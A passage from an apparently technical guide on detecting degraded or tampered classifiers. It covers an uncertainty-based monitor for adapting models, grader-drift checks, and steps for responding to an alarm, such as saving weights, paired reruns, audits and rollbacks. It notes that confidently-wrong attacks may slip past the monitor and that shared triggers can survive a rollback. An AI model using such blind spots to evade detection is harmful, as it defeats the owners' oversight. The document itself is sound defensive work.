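Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, instead use the main model's uncertainty, which they measure as one minus its highest class probability. They designed the monitor for adapting models, whose confidence changes over time. After each update, they run the model on 1,000 old labelled examples and reset the cut-off to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

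The experiments covered four adaptation methods on degraded images, school portraits and satellite pictures, usually with a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the rise in error rate. Each experiment had 20 runs. Under the most severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm after fewer than 25 batches of 32 images, or 800 images. It raised no alarm on unaltered images or on satellite pictures where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into predicting a single class, which checking class frequencies would also have revealed.

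A monitor with labels was faster, as it must be whenever the method's assumption holds. Schirmer and colleagues show in graphs that the label-free error limit closely followed the labelled one, but they don't quantify the difference in delay. They acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection does more harm than a false alarm.

The assumption is that uncertain but correct answers don't increase by more than the number of confident errors allows. Checking this requires labels from current traffic. The assumption held in nearly all the tests with adapting models, but failed throughout the severe-noise test when the model did not adapt.

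Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. An attack that makes the model confidently wrong easily satisfies the assumption, because the inequality permits confident errors, so the monitor may not raise an alarm. None of these experiments included a deliberate attack.

All three monitors also average over all predictions since monitoring began, which delays detection after a long quiet spell. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 2,000 predictions to pass 15%, even without sampling noise. In the severe-noise test, the noise was there from the first batch, so this delay did not arise. Regularly restarting a monitor limits the delay but creates more chances for a false alarm.

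### Responding to an alarm

The owner should first save the recent inputs and outputs and a copy of the weights in memory. Restarting the service may replace corrupted weights with clean ones and destroy the evidence of tampering.

The easiest next step is a paired rerun, which puts the saved inputs through a clean copy of the model. If the deployed model doesn't adapt during use and its answers differ from the copy's by more than rounding error, the owner can roll it back without waiting for labels.

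Li automates a similar check with a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The current grading model rescores them at regular intervals, and since the examples never change, only a change in the grader can move the results. After an alarm on live traffic, the system waits for a set period before it attributes the alarm to the traffic, in case the fixed examples raise an alarm too. With a wait of 300 items, it correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs after a change to the grader's instructions. The grader must rescore the fixed examples often enough to reveal such a change before the wait ends, or the system will wrongly attribute the alarm to the traffic.

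If the rerun gives the same answers, the model is probably intact, and the owner needs a labelled audit to tell altered inputs from an ordinary change in traffic. It is best to label a random sample of predictions from the class that the model now predicts more often. In the toy attack, 45 of the 145 "cat" predictions are wrong, so a sample of 20 would contain about six errors. A real increase in cats would leave the error rate for that class roughly unchanged.

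Rolling back a fixed model is easy, but rolling back one that adapts can lower its accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues stop adaptation when the alarm sounds. The owner can then reset the model to its original version or take it offline and retrain it. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, resetting the attacked model would have raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-C inputs by about 10 percentage points but lowered it on CIFAR-10-C by about 23. In the second case, the owner would do better to reset the model and then let it adapt only to inputs from trusted users.

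The owner can test a rollback by sending a random part of the traffic to the restored model and comparing its class frequencies with the suspect model's. Software companies test new releases similarly. Lindon and Malek describe a streaming service that compared successful video starts under its old and new software. In less than a second, their test detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices, and the company stopped the release.

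If the restored model behaves just like the suspect one, the cause may be altered inputs or a trigger that both models share. Another rollback won't help in either case. The owner has to find and block the source of the altered inputs, or replace the model with one trained on data the attacker could not reach.
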